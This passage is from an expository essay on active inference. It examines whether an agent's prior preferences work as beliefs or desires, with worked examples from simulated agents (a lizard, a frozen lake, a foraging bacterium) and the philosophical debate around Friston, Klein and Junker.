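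But the merger can't be complete, because an agent can use the target as a model for interpreting the past but not as a forecast. Hafner and colleagues point out that Bayesian reasoning normally assumes that future inputs will follow the model. An agent that assumed this about a future it could influence would never act, "because there would be no need to intervene". To choose an action, it needs an estimate of what will actually happen, which they suggest it could get by planning with a learned model of the world.

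### Recent equivalence results

Sweeney and colleagues show that active inference shares much of its mathematics with reinforcement learning, optimal control and several other theories. Their basic model represents the agent's goals as a fixed distribution outside its generative model.

One of their constructions instead puts the goal inside the generative model, in the likelihood, but only for the future. Up to the present, the agent uses its ordinary observation model to work out where it is. For the future, it uses a likelihood based on its preferences, as if it had already observed the outcomes it wants. If the world is linear and the noise is Gaussian, this produces a Kalman filter for the past and a linear–quadratic regulator for the future, the conventional two-module design that Baltieri and Buckley compared with active inference in the sliding-block task. A theorist can therefore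 write perception and control as a single inference without letting the goal affect the agent's estimate of the present.

In *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Adamiat, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a similar design for a mountain car controlled by simulated spiking neurons. They take an ordinary model of how the car moves and add a factor for preferred observations at each future step. Standard inference on this larger model then yields the actions. Levine's warning about optimism applies in principle to any model of this kind, though it matters little for a car whose movements are largely predictable.

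Adamiat and colleagues call active inference a form of control as inference, while Sweeney and colleagues call control as inference a special case of active inference. Each claim can be true of some versions, because researchers use each name for several different formulas. We can therefore learn little about goals and beliefs from an equivalence result until we know which versions it covers.

### In the mathematics or only in the vocabulary

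A more direct check is to change the goal and see whether any of the agent's estimates or forecasts change before it acts. When we swapped the numbers in the lizard's C, it was still 89 percent sure that it was in the shade, and its forecast for each plan stayed the same. If we raise the expected position of the hand on the ruler from 10 to 12, the agent's first estimate of the hand's position goes from 9 to 10.8, although the hand is still at 0.

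| Formulation | Where the goal is | What happens to the unbiased model |
|---|---|---|
| Biased prior over observations | C | Survives, because the agent perceives and forecasts with it |
| Biased prior over states, for scoring plans | A preference over states | Survives in the same way |
| Biased prior over states, for perceiving | The prior itself | Lost, so the goal distorts the estimate |
| Biased likelihood | The table linking states to observations | Lost, unless the agent keeps a second table or biases only the future |
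| Control as inference, dynamics free | A factor for reward | Survives as a starting point, but the goal distorts the odds used to choose |
| Control as inference, dynamics fixed | A factor for reward | Survives |
| Free energy of the expected future | A biased copy of the model | Survives |
| Single target distribution | The target | Survives only if the agent forecasts with something else |

The standard planning version of active inference passes this check, as long as the agent knows what it has just done. A designer could then call C a "prior", a "bias" or a "preference" without changing any calculation. The one-step version fails, and so do agents that use a biased likelihood in place of their ordinary one. Control as inference can pass or fail, depending on whether the designer holds the dynamics fixed. Without that restriction, an agent with a perfectly accurate model still acts as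 though a gamble with a one-in-ten chance would probably succeed, even though supporters of control as inference often present it as the method that keeps goals and beliefs separate.

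## Is a prior preference a belief or a desire?

An agent that acts only to avoid surprise should find a dark, quiet room and stay there, since little in it would be surprising, but people don't do this. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection to Friston's theory through a conversation between an information theorist, a physicist and a philosopher.

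Any solution to the dark room problem has to give the agent something that makes it leave the room. Active inference uses a prior belief, which critics say is a desire under another name. In planning agents, the disputed belief is C, the distribution over preferred observations.

The usual answer to the dark room problem is that surprise depends on the agent's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) calls the problem a "misapprehension" for this reason. Suppose a person's model gives darkness a probability of 0.02 during waking hours. Each of those moments spent in the dark then has a surprise of −ln 0.02, or 3.9, even if the darkness never changes, while a moment in the light has a surprise of only −ln 0.98, or 0.02. A bat's model might instead give darkness a probability of 0.98, so the bat would stay in a dark room that the person would leave.

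Sun and Firestone (2020), in *The Dark Room Problem*, accept that such a prior would get the agent out of the room. But they quote the philosopher Colin Klein's remark that "predicting hunger is not the same as being motivated by it". If someone lying in the dark accurately forecasts tomorrow's hunger, the hunger produces no prediction error when it comes, unless the person also still expects to be fed. The agent therefore needs both an accurate forecast of hunger and an expectation of food that the forecast doesn't change.

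Sun and Firestone also compare the answer to the way the psychologist B. F. Skinner defended behaviourism. Skinner explained behaviour by reinforcement, and Noam Chomsky pointed out that children imitate the noise of cars and aeroplanes when nobody rewards them. Skinner answered that they reinforce themselves. Chomsky replied that this was either false or so flexible that it could explain any behaviour. Sun and Firestone see the same danger in saying that people leave dark rooms because they predict they won't linger in them, or give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds.

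The charge of triviality applies to desires too, so it doesn't favour either side. "She gave to charity because she wanted to" explains very little unless we have other evidence of what she wants. Both a prior and a desire can help explain behaviour if they also predict what someone will do in a new setting, but they are trivial if we infer them only from the behaviour they are meant to explain.

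### Leaving out of curiosity

Another answer is that the agent leaves to learn something. Seth, Millidge and colleagues (2020) argue in *Curious Inferences* that an agent that minimises its expected free energy has to explore, even if this brings more surprise at first.

Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, simulated an agent that left a dark room for different reasons, and distinguished a drive for information from a drive for reward. To see how these drives interact, suppose a planning agent will certainly see darkness if it stays. It thinks light and darkness are equally likely outside, and one look would show which is there. Leaving therefore always offers 0.69 units of information, and staying offers none. As before, a lower score is better.

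| What the agent prefers | Score for staying | Score for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (C is 0.5 for each) | 0.69 | 0 |
| Light (C is 0.9 for light) | 2.30 | 0.51 |
| Darkness (C is 0.9 for darkness) | 0.11 | 0.51 |

Curiosity is enough to make an agent without preferences leave a dark room, but not an agent that strongly prefers the dark. The answer based on curiosity therefore assumes at least that C doesn't favour dark rooms.

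Seth and colleagues say that the reward for information follows naturally from the mathematics. Millidge, who co-wrote their letter, had disputed this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, so it isn't clear that avoiding surprise is enough to make an agent curious.

Curiosity also leaves a good deal of human behaviour unexplained. Sun and Firestone's second letter, *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, mentions people who replay a favourite song they know by heart, and a terminally ill patient who takes a longed-for trip. Neither activity would do much to improve the person's predictions. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail. A modeller could add songs and trips to C, but would then be listing what the person likes.

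### Optimistic predictions

In *Controlled Optimism*, Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark (2020) argue that an agent's predictions have to be biased towards favourable outcomes, because the agent acts to make them true. For example, the body goes on predicting enough glucose throughout a famine, which keeps the animal looking for food. Researchers call an expectation like this, held against the evidence and made true by acting, an optimistic prior.

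On their account, precision determines whether a prediction works as a goal or as a belief. In a hunger striker, a social or political expectation has temporarily gained more precision than the body's expectation of food. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths may find out that she isn't and revise her view of herself, which turns "something goal-like into something belief-like". They describe direction of fit as "a constant negotiation, rather than set in stone".

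The child's belief that she is good at maths seems to be separate from her desire to be good at it. She can lose the belief and keep the desire, which is often why a child who does badly in a test works harder for the next one. If a single prediction represented both, correcting the belief would weaken the desire.

Van de Cruys and colleagues also cite the placebo effect, in which a confident expectation of pain relief reduces pain and even alters responses in the spinal cord. This is good evidence that expectations can change the body. But nearly all patients in pain want relief, and the size of the effect depends on how confidently they expect it. A patient can badly want relief and expect none, which is a problem for the view that wanting relief is a way of expecting it.

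Sun and Firestone also object to the word "optimistic". An optimist expects what they want to happen, so we can't tell which of someone's predictions are optimistic without knowing their desires. An ascetic who predicts a day of solitary meditation is being optimistic, but someone who had hoped for a feast might find the same prediction gloomy. They add that evolutionary drives can't determine which predictions are optimistic, since the ascetic's desires don't follow those drives. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) makes a similar point from within the free energy literature, arguing that an agent that sought out dark rooms would also count as optimistic, because it too would expect to end up where it usually does.

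Defenders could stop calling these predictions optimistic and say only that some predictions resist evidence and drive action, whether or not the outcome is good. But this makes a second objection from Sun and Firestone more pressing. Suppose someone going out for the evening predicts, from experience, that she will drink too much, so she asks her friends to keep an eye on her and takes less money. If predictions drive action by making themselves true, hers should have led her to drink too much, not to take steps to prevent it.

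Van de Cruys and colleagues partly answer this by saying that precise predictions about the body's own position and movement are the ones that engage the muscles. No reflex carries out a forecast of a stock market crash, so the forecast needn't cause a crash. The forecast of a drunken evening isn't yet a prediction about how her arm will move, either. This explains why the forecast doesn't make her drink, but not why it makes her leave money at home.

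A planning agent handles this easily. Suppose she predicts an 80 percent chance of drinking too much if she takes her bank card and a 20 percent chance if she takes a little cash, and her C gives drinking too much a probability of 0.1. If she can always tell afterwards whether she drank too much, the card has a risk of 1.36 and the cash 0.04. Her pessimistic forecast counts against taking the card because the model compares it with a separate preference.

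Planning models can also represent optimism as an ordinary mistaken belief. *An Active Inference Model of the Optimism Bias* (2025) treats it as a belief that the environment offers good outcomes. Its example is someone who expects to catch fish in a river where pollution has killed them all. A model that represents preferences separately, in C, can distinguish this person from someone who knows the fish are dead and still wants fish.

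### The desert landscape

Some theorists are willing to eliminate desires altogether. In the "desert landscape" view, the mind contains predictions but, in Clark's (2013) words, "neither goals nor reward signals as such". Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum report in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* (2024) that Clark resisted the view at the time and that Friston has at least sometimes endorsed it.

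According to Junker and colleagues, Clark's later position is that a desire is a prediction of what we would observe if we acted in a certain way. On this view, we predict that we are already in the desired state, which creates an error that we act to remove. The prediction's precision determines how strongly it motivates us. In their 2022 textbook, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston extend the idea to planning agents, which they say have "an implicit prior belief" that they will realise their preferences. They acknowledge that replacing value with belief looks strange to anyone used to reinforcement learning.

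Treating a prior preference as a belief is attractive because the theory would then need only one kind of state and one process, the reduction of prediction error, to explain perception, movement and motivation. *Hierarchical Active Inference* (2018) says that the theory needs no separate representation of how attractive an outcome is, because the outcome's prior probability already represents this.

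For the lizard, this economy is in name only, because calling its preferences beliefs saves no storage or computation. Its C holds two numbers, 0.9 for warmth and 0.1 for cold. A designer who thought in terms of reward would store their logarithms, −0.105 and −2.303, and could use them in the same formula. Either way, the lizard needs two numbers in addition to A, B and D.

The one-step version does achieve the economy, because one state serves as both estimate and target. But that state represented the hand as being at 9 when it was at 0. Klein, in a note to *What do predictive coders want?*, calls it absurd to suppose that we act because we hallucinate the goal and so move towards it. Defenders can limit the distortion with sensory attenuation, but they then face the difficulties about monitoring movement that Yon, Heyes and Press raised.

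Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, also doubts that this kind of simplicity is evidence about brains. A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, needs only a few states and symbols, but its inputs need complex coding. Nobody takes the machine's simplicity as a reason to think that the mind is a universal Turing machine.

In a later note in *Predictive Processing*, Klein (2020) applies this to the idea that the brain saves capacity by passing on only its errors. Suppose you open your front door and see an elephant. If the error signal indicates only that your brain's guess was wrong, the brain has to guess again many times. If the signal is detailed enough to correct the guess in one step, it already contains enough to describe the elephant, and the brain could have sent that description instead. Klein accepts that error signals are worth using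 in some tasks, such as motor control, but says that theorists have to show this case by case.

### Two theories with one name

Much of the argument so far doesn't distinguish agents like the hand on the ruler from agents like the lizard, but Smith and colleagues do. They argue that active inference models of decision-making contain desires, while models of motor control need not. In their reading, the planning equations contain terms for what an agent desires and how strongly, although the terms aren't called desires. The lizard's C fits this description. It gives warmth a higher probability than cold, and it would express a weaker desire if it gave warmth 0.6 instead of 0.9.

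Junker and colleagues make nearly the same distinction within predictive processing, a broader family of theories that explain the mind by its predictions of sensory input. Optimistic predictive processing, as they call it, explains action by optimistic priors, as in the mountain car example, where the car's model predicted forces that would carry it uphill. Preference predictive processing explains action by expected free energy. They trace this version to a 2015 paper on epistemic value by Friston, Rigoli and colleagues, and they argue that only this version is Humean. A Humean theory, named after David Hume, holds that action requires both beliefs and desires and that desires can't be reduced to beliefs.

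Their example of a dieter shows what the extra state can do. In the optimistic version, she has to predict stubbornly that she won't eat the cake. In the preference version, she can recognise that the cake would satisfy one of her preferences and still choose a plan that fits her diet, because she is more confident in that plan.

They also worry about what adjusts precision in the optimistic version. If a person resists cake because her brain raises the precision of the right prediction at the right moment, something has to select that prediction. Saying that she selects it herself would either reintroduce desire or explain an agent by putting a smaller agent inside it. It is fair to ask for an explanation here, but planning models need one too, for the dieter's confidence in her plan.

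Another argument from Junker and colleagues is weaker. They ask how a donkey standing between two equally attractive bales of hay could choose if it has only two equally precise predictions. Adding desires doesn't help, because the donkey wants both bales equally. They suggest that a separate intention might break the tie, and they reject random noise as an answer because it would mean the options were no longer equal. But a planning agent that draws its action at random from two equally probable plans does choose, and the bales remain equal.

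### Wanting red in a blue world

Their best argument uses an agent whose surroundings may be red or blue. Its prior preference, C, favours seeing red. At first it doesn't know which places are which colour, so it explores and finds only blue. It learns this correctly and stores it in A, the table that links places to observations, while C stays the same. The agent now believes its world is blue and still prefers red.

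Suppose C gives red a probability of 0.9. The agent starts as if it had seen one red place and one blue one, then visits 20 places that are all blue. It now gives the next place a 1 in 22 chance of being red, or about 4.5 percent. Every plan has a risk of about 2.02, so the preference gives the agent no reason to choose one over another, and an observer might think it had stopped caring about colour. Then a door opens onto a place that the agent thinks is equally likely to be red or blue. Going through has a risk of about 0.51, so the agent favours the door.

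A one-step agent could also keep expecting red, but the expectation would distort what it saw, as in the example of the hand on the ruler.

Junker and colleagues give two marks by which C counts as a desire. The agent uses it as a benchmark for ranking plans, and it doesn't change when the agent updates its beliefs about how the world works. (If C can change at all, it must do so by rules of its own.)

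Neither mark alone is enough to identify a desire. A lizard might believe that a certain rock is sunny and never revise that belief, whatever the evidence. This would be a stubborn error in B, not a desire. Beliefs also help to rank plans, since the lizard crawls to the rock partly because it thinks the rock is sunny. The two marks work better together because a benchmark, in this sense, is what the agent compares its forecast with. C is that benchmark, while the belief about the rock goes into the forecast.

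A defender of the textbook could answer that C is still the agent's belief about what a creature of its kind will observe. Junker and colleagues consider this reading and reply that the label misdescribes what C does. If the belief is supposed to be a forecast, there is another reason to reject this reading. An agent's overall probability for an observation must be an average of its probabilities under the plans it might follow. The lizard expects warmth with a probability of 0.28 if it stays and 0.83 if it crawls, so no mixture of the two plans can give 0.9. In the blue world, before the door opens, every plan gives red a probability of 0.045 while C gives it 0.9, so the agent would be contradicting itself if both numbers were forecasts of the next observation.

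The textbook is more convincing about plans. The lizard's 77 percent for crawling is a prediction of its own behaviour, and it does crawl. But the lizard makes that prediction by comparing its forecasts with C, so C still has to come from elsewhere.

The red-and-blue argument depends on C staying fixed or changing by its own rules. Some modellers update C from the same observations as the agent's other beliefs, and Junker and colleagues accept that this threatens the distinction. They agree with Klein that an agent must learn what to value by a different rule from the one it uses to learn what is true.

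### Does the free energy principle abolish desires anyway?

Junker and colleagues end with a more general objection. According to the free energy principle, anything that persists, such as a living organism, will at least appear to minimise free energy. If that covers everything an organism does, it might seem to leave no room for desires, whatever a particular model contains.

They answer that whether the principle rules out desires depends on how we read it. It might describe the mechanism by which organisms persist, in which case it would rule out desires only if every mechanism that minimises free energy excluded them. Or it might mean only that we can describe any persisting system as if it minimised free energy. That description could fit a rock, an oil drop and a person equally well, so it can't show that the person has no desires. Smith and colleagues take a compatible view, suggesting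 that other systems under the principle may have partial, "as if" counterparts of desire.

The second reading protects the principle, but only by making it irrelevant to this dispute. The first reading would need an argument that no free energy mechanism can contain desires. That is hard to give, because Friston's own planning models infer the present state by minimising variational free energy and also contain a C with both of Junker and colleagues' marks. Planning models don't depend on the principle anyway, since a modeller can use expected free energy to choose actions without any view about what it takes for a system to persist. Klein thinks the principle might escape the dark room problem, but only as a highly idealised model that isn't literally true of real organisms.

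### Words and mechanism

Friston has co-authored both answers. In the 2020 letter, he, Van de Cruys and Clark deny any essential difference between desires and predictions. But Wilson, Albarracin, Friston and colleagues (2026) write in *Active Inference* that the theory "explicitly preserves this classical structure" of beliefs and desires. They identify beliefs with the agent's posterior over hidden states and model parameters, and desires with its prior preferences over observations. An agent can then believe that it is in one state while desiring an outcome that hasn't happened.

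The 2022 textbook and the 2026 paper disagree only in wording. Both describe a planning agent that scores its forecasts against a prior preference, and in both the preference is the log of a prior probability. Calling it a belief in the technical sense is harmless, since that sense covers any probability distribution. But it is a mistake to conclude from this that the agent has no desires in the ordinary sense.

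Dewhurst suggests in *Folk Psychology and the Bayesian Brain* why people care so much about which word to use. We also use everyday talk of beliefs and desires to tell stories about people and to judge what they ought to do, and it was never a detailed account of the brain. Scientists could therefore revise the terms, or drop them from their models, and the rest of us could go on saying that someone wants a drink.

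The 2020 letter also makes the mechanistic claim that one state can shift between goal and belief as its precision changes. This is true of the hand on the ruler, where the agent's estimate follows the senses more closely if the prior loses precision. But weakening the lizard's preference, C, doesn't turn it into a belief about the temperature. If we flatten C from 0.9 to 0.5, the lizard stops caring whether it feels warm, and its estimate of where it is stays the same.

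Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, still calls the dichotomy unnecessary. He defines desire as an inference that begins with the agent's general emotional state and ends with how much precision to give particular plans. This is a substantive proposal about where motivation comes from. But Krupnik uses "desire" for a process that sets confidence in plans, while Junker and colleagues use it for the outcomes against which the agent judges those plans, and the same agent could have both.

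The distinction matters in practice for artificial agents. Wilson and colleagues propose that, as agents get better at seeking information for themselves, people will have to govern them less by external limits and more by adjusting their prior preferences. That is possible only if people can find the preferences in the agent and change them without also changing its beliefs.

A designer who writes a planning model puts C in its own table, so the model's behaviour can't show that brains do the same. Klein notes more generally that even a very precise mathematical fit to behaviour doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. Evidence for a separate preference in the brain would have to show that something can change what a person pursues without changing their forecasts. The cases of addiction that Yon and colleagues describe suggest this can happen, since a person can feel driven to take a drug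 they no longer expect to enjoy.

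## What happens when goals and beliefs are learned from the same experience?

In the simplest version of active inference, thirsty people drink water because they predict that they will. A walker with an empty bottle has to keep predicting this through hours without a drink, or she would stop looking for water. But she also has to revise the prediction when she learns that the stream she has found is contaminated. Klein presents this kind of problem in *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), and Junker and colleagues restate it as a dilemma. A prediction can drive action only if it resists revision, but the agent can learn that an action is no longer worthwhile only if the prediction can be revised.

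Suppose the walker stores her prediction as a tally of 99 thirsty hours with a drink and 1 without, which makes a drink 99 percent likely. If she updates the tally in the ordinary way, 98 dry hours bring the prediction down to 50 percent, so she expects water less as her need for it grows. If the tally is 99 million to 1 million, the dry hours hardly change the prediction, but a warning about the stream hardly changes it either.

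The agent could add an exception and predict that she will drink when thirsty unless the water is contaminated. Junker and colleagues reply that ordinary Bayesian updating can't apply this exception, because it would also treat the hours she goes without drinking as evidence. She would need further conditions for when evidence counts. For example, boiling makes some contaminated water safe, and someone close to dying of thirst might be better off drinking it anyway. An animal would have to start life with an almost endless list of such conditions.

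A defender could shorten the list by protecting a more general prediction, such as staying healthy, and letting the walker learn that this stream won't keep her healthy. That works for the stream, but one prediction is now protected from evidence in a way the others aren't, and this protection is much of what critics mean by a desire.

Junker and colleagues prefer to let the agent change its desires directly. The walker can come to prefer bottled drinks without changing her other beliefs. They quote the philosopher David Lewis, who wrote that "Any values can go with any credences", where a credence is a degree of belief. A planning agent seems well suited to this, because it stores its preferences in C and its beliefs about the world in A and B. But if C can change, whether it stays independent of A and B depends on what changes it.

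### Learning a preference by counting

Planning agents usually learn A and B by keeping tallies, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference* (2023) gives the rule for A. For each observation, the agent divides one count among the possible states in proportion to their probability. Suppose the lizard's tally for the sun is 9 warm and 1 cold. If it feels cold while 80 percent sure it is in the sun, the cold tally rises to 1.8, and the probability of feeling warm in the sun falls from 0.9 to 0.83. According to *Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025), agents generally update their tallies at the end of an episode, so they learn much more slowly than they perceive.

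C normally has no tally. *pymdp* (2022), which describes a software library for building planning agents, defines learning as updating the tallies for A, B and D. But a designer can give C a tally too, as Sajid, Tigas and colleagues (2021) do in *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning*. Their rule is

c(i) ← c(i) + α·r(i)

where c(i) is the tally for outcome i, r(i) is 1 if that outcome occurred and 0 if it didn't, and α is the learning rate. The average preference for an outcome is its share of the total tally. The rule takes no account of whether an outcome is good for the agent.

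Suppose the lizard starts with a tally of 1 for warm and 1 for cold, so that C is flat. When it feels cold and has to decide whether to crawl to the rock, it is about equally likely to go or stay. Over the next day, it feels cold eight times and warm twice. With α at 1, the tallies become 3 for warm and 9 for cold, and C now gives 0.75 to feeling cold. If the lizard faces the same decision again, it has a 65 percent chance of staying in the shade. Staying will probably add more cold to the tally, which will make it more likely to stay the next time.

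Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Active inference: demystified and compared*, tested this kind of learning on a simulated frozen lake with nine tiles. One tile holds a Frisbee and another is a hole, and the agent can't leave either once it gets there. An agent with a fixed C that strongly favoured the Frisbee scored an average of 99.9 out of 100 when the two tiles stayed in place. An agent with a flat C that couldn't learn scored 50, because it ended up in the hole as often as at the Frisbee.

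The agents then learned C, starting from a tally of 1 for every outcome. Some agents came across the hole first, kept falling into it and learned to prefer it. Others kept reaching the Frisbee and learned to prefer that. In a further test, the agents also learned A, which gave them a reason to explore every tile, but after five attempts an agent still went straight to the hole.

A single fall can have a large effect, because the agent goes on observing the hole until the episode ends. If it falls in on its third move, a 15-step episode contains three observations of safe tiles and 12 of the hole. With α at 1 and one C for the whole episode, its preferences would then be 72 percent for the hole, 22 percent for safe tiles and 6 percent for the Frisbee. (The simulated agents learned a separate preference for each step.)

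Sajid, Ball and colleagues describe the agent as concluding, "I am the sort of creature that enjoys spending time in holes". The tally records that the agent spends time in holes, but nothing in the simulation corresponds to enjoying it.

### Does the preference still do anything?

Junker and colleagues' agent, which is set to prefer red in a blue world, can illustrate how learning by counting observations affects a preference. When C was fixed at 0.9 for red, the agent favoured the door that might lead to red.

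Suppose C is instead a tally that starts at 9 red and 1 blue, and the agent then visits 80 blue places. C now gives red a probability of 0.1, and the agent's forecast for the next place gives red about 0.01. When the door opens onto a place that is equally likely to be red or blue, going through has a risk of 0.51 and staying has a risk of 0.07. The agent stays because the blue visits have removed its preference for red. Similarly, when the hand's expectation could change with experience during the movement, the hand and the expectation each moved toward the other.

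If the agent keeps to one routine for long enough, C becomes nearly identical to the agent's forecast for that routine. The preference then only gives the agent a reason to continue the routine. C is still a separate table that the agent uses to rank plans, but it no longer has the other mark of a desire, which is staying fixed when the agent learns what the world is like.

Sajid, Ball and colleagues defend the hole-seeking agents. They argue that an agent succeeds in active inference by developing and maintaining a consistent pattern of behaviour, whether or not it collects reward, and that it can do this in a hole. They add that an agent learns to prefer outcomes it can achieve, and that these outcomes support its viability. Learning preferences also spares the designer from writing a reward function, which is easy to get wrong.

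The argument from viability is somewhat persuasive for animals, since those that habitually sought out deadly situations left few descendants. It is less persuasive for the lake, where falling into a hole doesn't harm the agent and the next episode begins as usual. A lizard that learned its preferences this way in a cold spring could keep preferring the cold even if that eventually killed it.

### Agents that stare at walls

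Sajid, Tigas and colleagues tried preference learning in larger environments, with neural networks as the world model. They trained the networks, then froze them so that only the preferences could change. Some agents learned preferences over the model's internal states, and others over the reward signal, which they treated as an ordinary observation.

One environment was a larger frozen lake with no reward for reaching the goal. When the map stayed the same, agents that learned preferences over states kept to a small area and became increasingly confident that they preferred it. When the map changed every 20 steps, they explored the most, because they kept meeting new states. When it changed at every step, they went back to satisfying their preferences and headed straight for one of two favourite locations, whatever the map looked like. Agents that learned preferences over the reward signal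 mostly came to prefer neutral tiles, because these covered most of the lake.

The other environment was a small three-dimensional room with grey walls and coloured floor tiles. The agents learned to prefer looking at the walls, and those that started next to a wall stayed there. Sajid, Tigas and colleagues explain that the agents quickly developed a preference for grey, and that the room offered few different states and the model could predict it well.

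This revives the dark room problem, because the usual answer relies on the agent's priors. If an agent learns its priors by counting and starts out facing a wall, it can learn to prefer the wall. These agents' planning score also rewarded gaining information, but a small, predictable room gave them little to learn.

Sajid, Tigas and colleagues acknowledge that designers who use the method give up control over what the agent does. They advise against using it for self-driving cars, for example, unless people supervise the agent while it acquires precise preferences.

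### How a goal can protect a false belief

Goals can also affect beliefs, even when C is fixed and has its own table, because an agent learns from its observations, which its goals influence. Tschantz, Seth and Buckley (2020), in *Learning action-oriented models through active inference*, studied this with a simulated bacterium looking for food. At each step, the bacterium senses whether it is facing towards or away from a chemical source. It can then run forward or tumble, which turns it in a random direction. A good strategy is to run when it faces the source and tumble when it doesn't.

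The bacterium prefers to face the source, but it has to learn what running and tumbling do. Tschantz and colleagues compared four ways of choosing actions during learning. Agents pursued only their preference, only information about their model, or both, or they acted at random. For each method, they trained 300 models for each of several learning periods. They then tested the models without further learning. Every agent pursued both its preference and information during the test, so any difference came from what the models had learned.

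After 4,000 learning steps, 36 percent of the agents that had pursued only their preference failed to get at least 50 units closer to the source. None of the other agents failed. Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps made no difference.

Tschantz and colleagues call this a "bad bootstrap". In one failed model they examined, the agent believed that tumbling was more likely than running to leave it facing the source, even when it was already facing the source. Suppose the agent gives tumbling a 50 percent chance of a good result and running only 40 percent, when running would nearly always work. It tumbles and gets a good result half the time, which confirms its estimate for tumbling. It never runs, so its estimate for running stays at 40 percent.

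The agent updates its tallies correctly after every tumble, and its preference affects only which action it tries. Its belief about running isn't wishful thinking, because the agent would be better off if it believed that running worked. Mazzaglia and colleagues compare an active inference agent to a "crooked scientist" because it looks for evidence that supports its biased hypothesis. The tumbling agent is more like an honest scientist who never runs the experiment that would prove her wrong.

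Tschantz and colleagues also describe the prior preference as a false belief, since the bacterium expects to face the source more often than an unbiased observer would predict. Action makes this expectation come true, but it also prevents the bacterium from testing its belief about running, so that belief stays false.

Curiosity can break the cycle. *Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) explains that curious agents seek observations that would add to small tallies, because that is where they have the most to learn. Tschantz and colleagues gave one of the failed models to an agent that valued information as well as its preferred observations. It tumbled for about 900 steps, until it had little left to learn from tumbling. Then it tried running, found that this kept it facing the source, and continued to run.

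Goals also affected what the successful agents learned. Those that pursued both preference and information learned to reach the source fastest, but their models were less accurate overall than the models of agents that sought only information or acted at random. They had learned mostly about running towards the source, or away from it when the experimenters reversed the preference.

### Four agents on a small grid

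Torresan and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they varied how the goal was specified. Their agents started in the top left corner of a nine-tile grid and had to reach the bottom right corner. They could always see which tile they were on, but had to learn where each move led. Some agents had hard preferences and others had soft ones, which were spread according to distance from the goal. Some also had an intermediate goal for each step. There were ten agents of each kind, and each agent had 200 episodes of five steps.

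| Preference | Intermediate goals | How well the agents reached the goal | What they learned about moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Yes | All ten succeeded in every episode from the eighth onwards | Mostly one route |
| Soft | Yes | Learned by about episode 17, with occasional failures afterwards | Mostly one route |
| Hard | No | At least 60 percent succeeded in most episodes after a sharp drop around episode 50 | More of the grid, including all six shortest routes |
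| Soft | No | Similar, but slightly better overall | More of the grid, including all six shortest routes |

Without intermediate goals, agents with soft preferences were on the goal tile 15 percent of the time, compared with 14.2 percent for those with hard preferences. The maximum possible was 20 percent, because the shortest route reaches the goal only on the last of the five steps. With ten agents of each kind, a difference this small is weak evidence that soft preferences work better.

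All four kinds of agent used the same rule to learn about moves, and none could change its preferences, but they learned different things. The agents with intermediate goals kept repeating one route, so they gathered little evidence about the rest of the grid. Torresan and colleagues suggest that the other agents might cope better if something blocked a path, though they didn't test this.

All of these agents also valued information about unfamiliar moves, so curiosity doesn't remove the influence of goals on learning. In this experiment, risk was the largest part of the expected free energy and mostly determined how agents ranked their plans. An agent may be curious enough to avoid a bad bootstrap and still remain ignorant of much of its surroundings.

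### Separate tables need separate rules

Torresan and colleagues leave the learning of preferences to future work, writing that active inference agents generally can't learn what they should do. For now, designers can set C themselves so that it doesn't follow experience. In *Learning Generative State Space Models for Active Inference*, Çatal, Wauthier and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to model the world from sequences of actions and observations, including on a real robot. The agent's preferred states didn't come from those sequences. Çatal and colleagues say that animals get such preferences from evolution and artificial agents get them from people.

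An agent with a fixed preference can still have a lot to learn about how to satisfy it. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020) describes agents that have a fixed preference for certain observations, which serve as rewards, and use tallies to learn which states produce them. When the lizard that prefers warmth learns about the heater in the shade, for example, its behaviour changes but its C doesn't. Similarly, the walker may want to quench her thirst without getting ill, in which case she would need to change only her belief about what the contaminated stream does to her.

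Making C learn more slowly is not enough to separate it from beliefs. In Sajid, Tigas and colleagues' experiments, C and the world model had separate tables, and the world model was frozen while C changed. The agents still came to prefer whatever they saw most, and a lower learning rate would only have delayed this.

A preference learned by counting can also become hard to change, which makes it look like a fixed goal. If the lizard's tallies are 3 warm and 9 cold, six more warm observations make its preferences equal. At 300 and 900, it needs 600. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) notes that beliefs learned with tallies become entrenched in this way unless the agent also forgets. But when Sajid, Tigas and colleagues removed accumulated tallies that represented preferences, the agents kept exploring and didn't settle on a preference.

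To keep goals and beliefs separate, we need a rule for C that depends on something other than how often an outcome occurs. Mazzaglia and colleagues mention learning preferences from an expert's demonstrations as one way to do this. The agent's own falls into a hole would then not count towards C, but the agent would copy any bad habits the expert had.

Preferences could also be learned from a separate signal of how good or bad an outcome was. Suppose the walker's preference for a drink falls only when the drink makes her ill. A hundred dry hours then leave her desire for water unchanged, but one bad drink can weaken it. Klein's dilemma seemed to rule out this combination. Her beliefs can follow the evidence throughout. This works only if her aversion to illness isn't itself learned from how often she is ill, or a long illness would teach her to prefer being ill. That aversion has to come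 from evolution or a designer.

Even when goals and beliefs have separate learning rules, goals still influence what evidence an agent gets. The tumbling bacterium had a fixed preference and a correct rule for learning from what it saw, but it kept a false belief because its preference gave it no reason to run.

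## Can behaviour alone tell a goal from a biased belief?

A designer can read an agent's preferences from its tables, but an observer who sees only its behaviour has to infer both its preferences and its beliefs. Active inference doesn't make this easier, because it represents both as probabilities.

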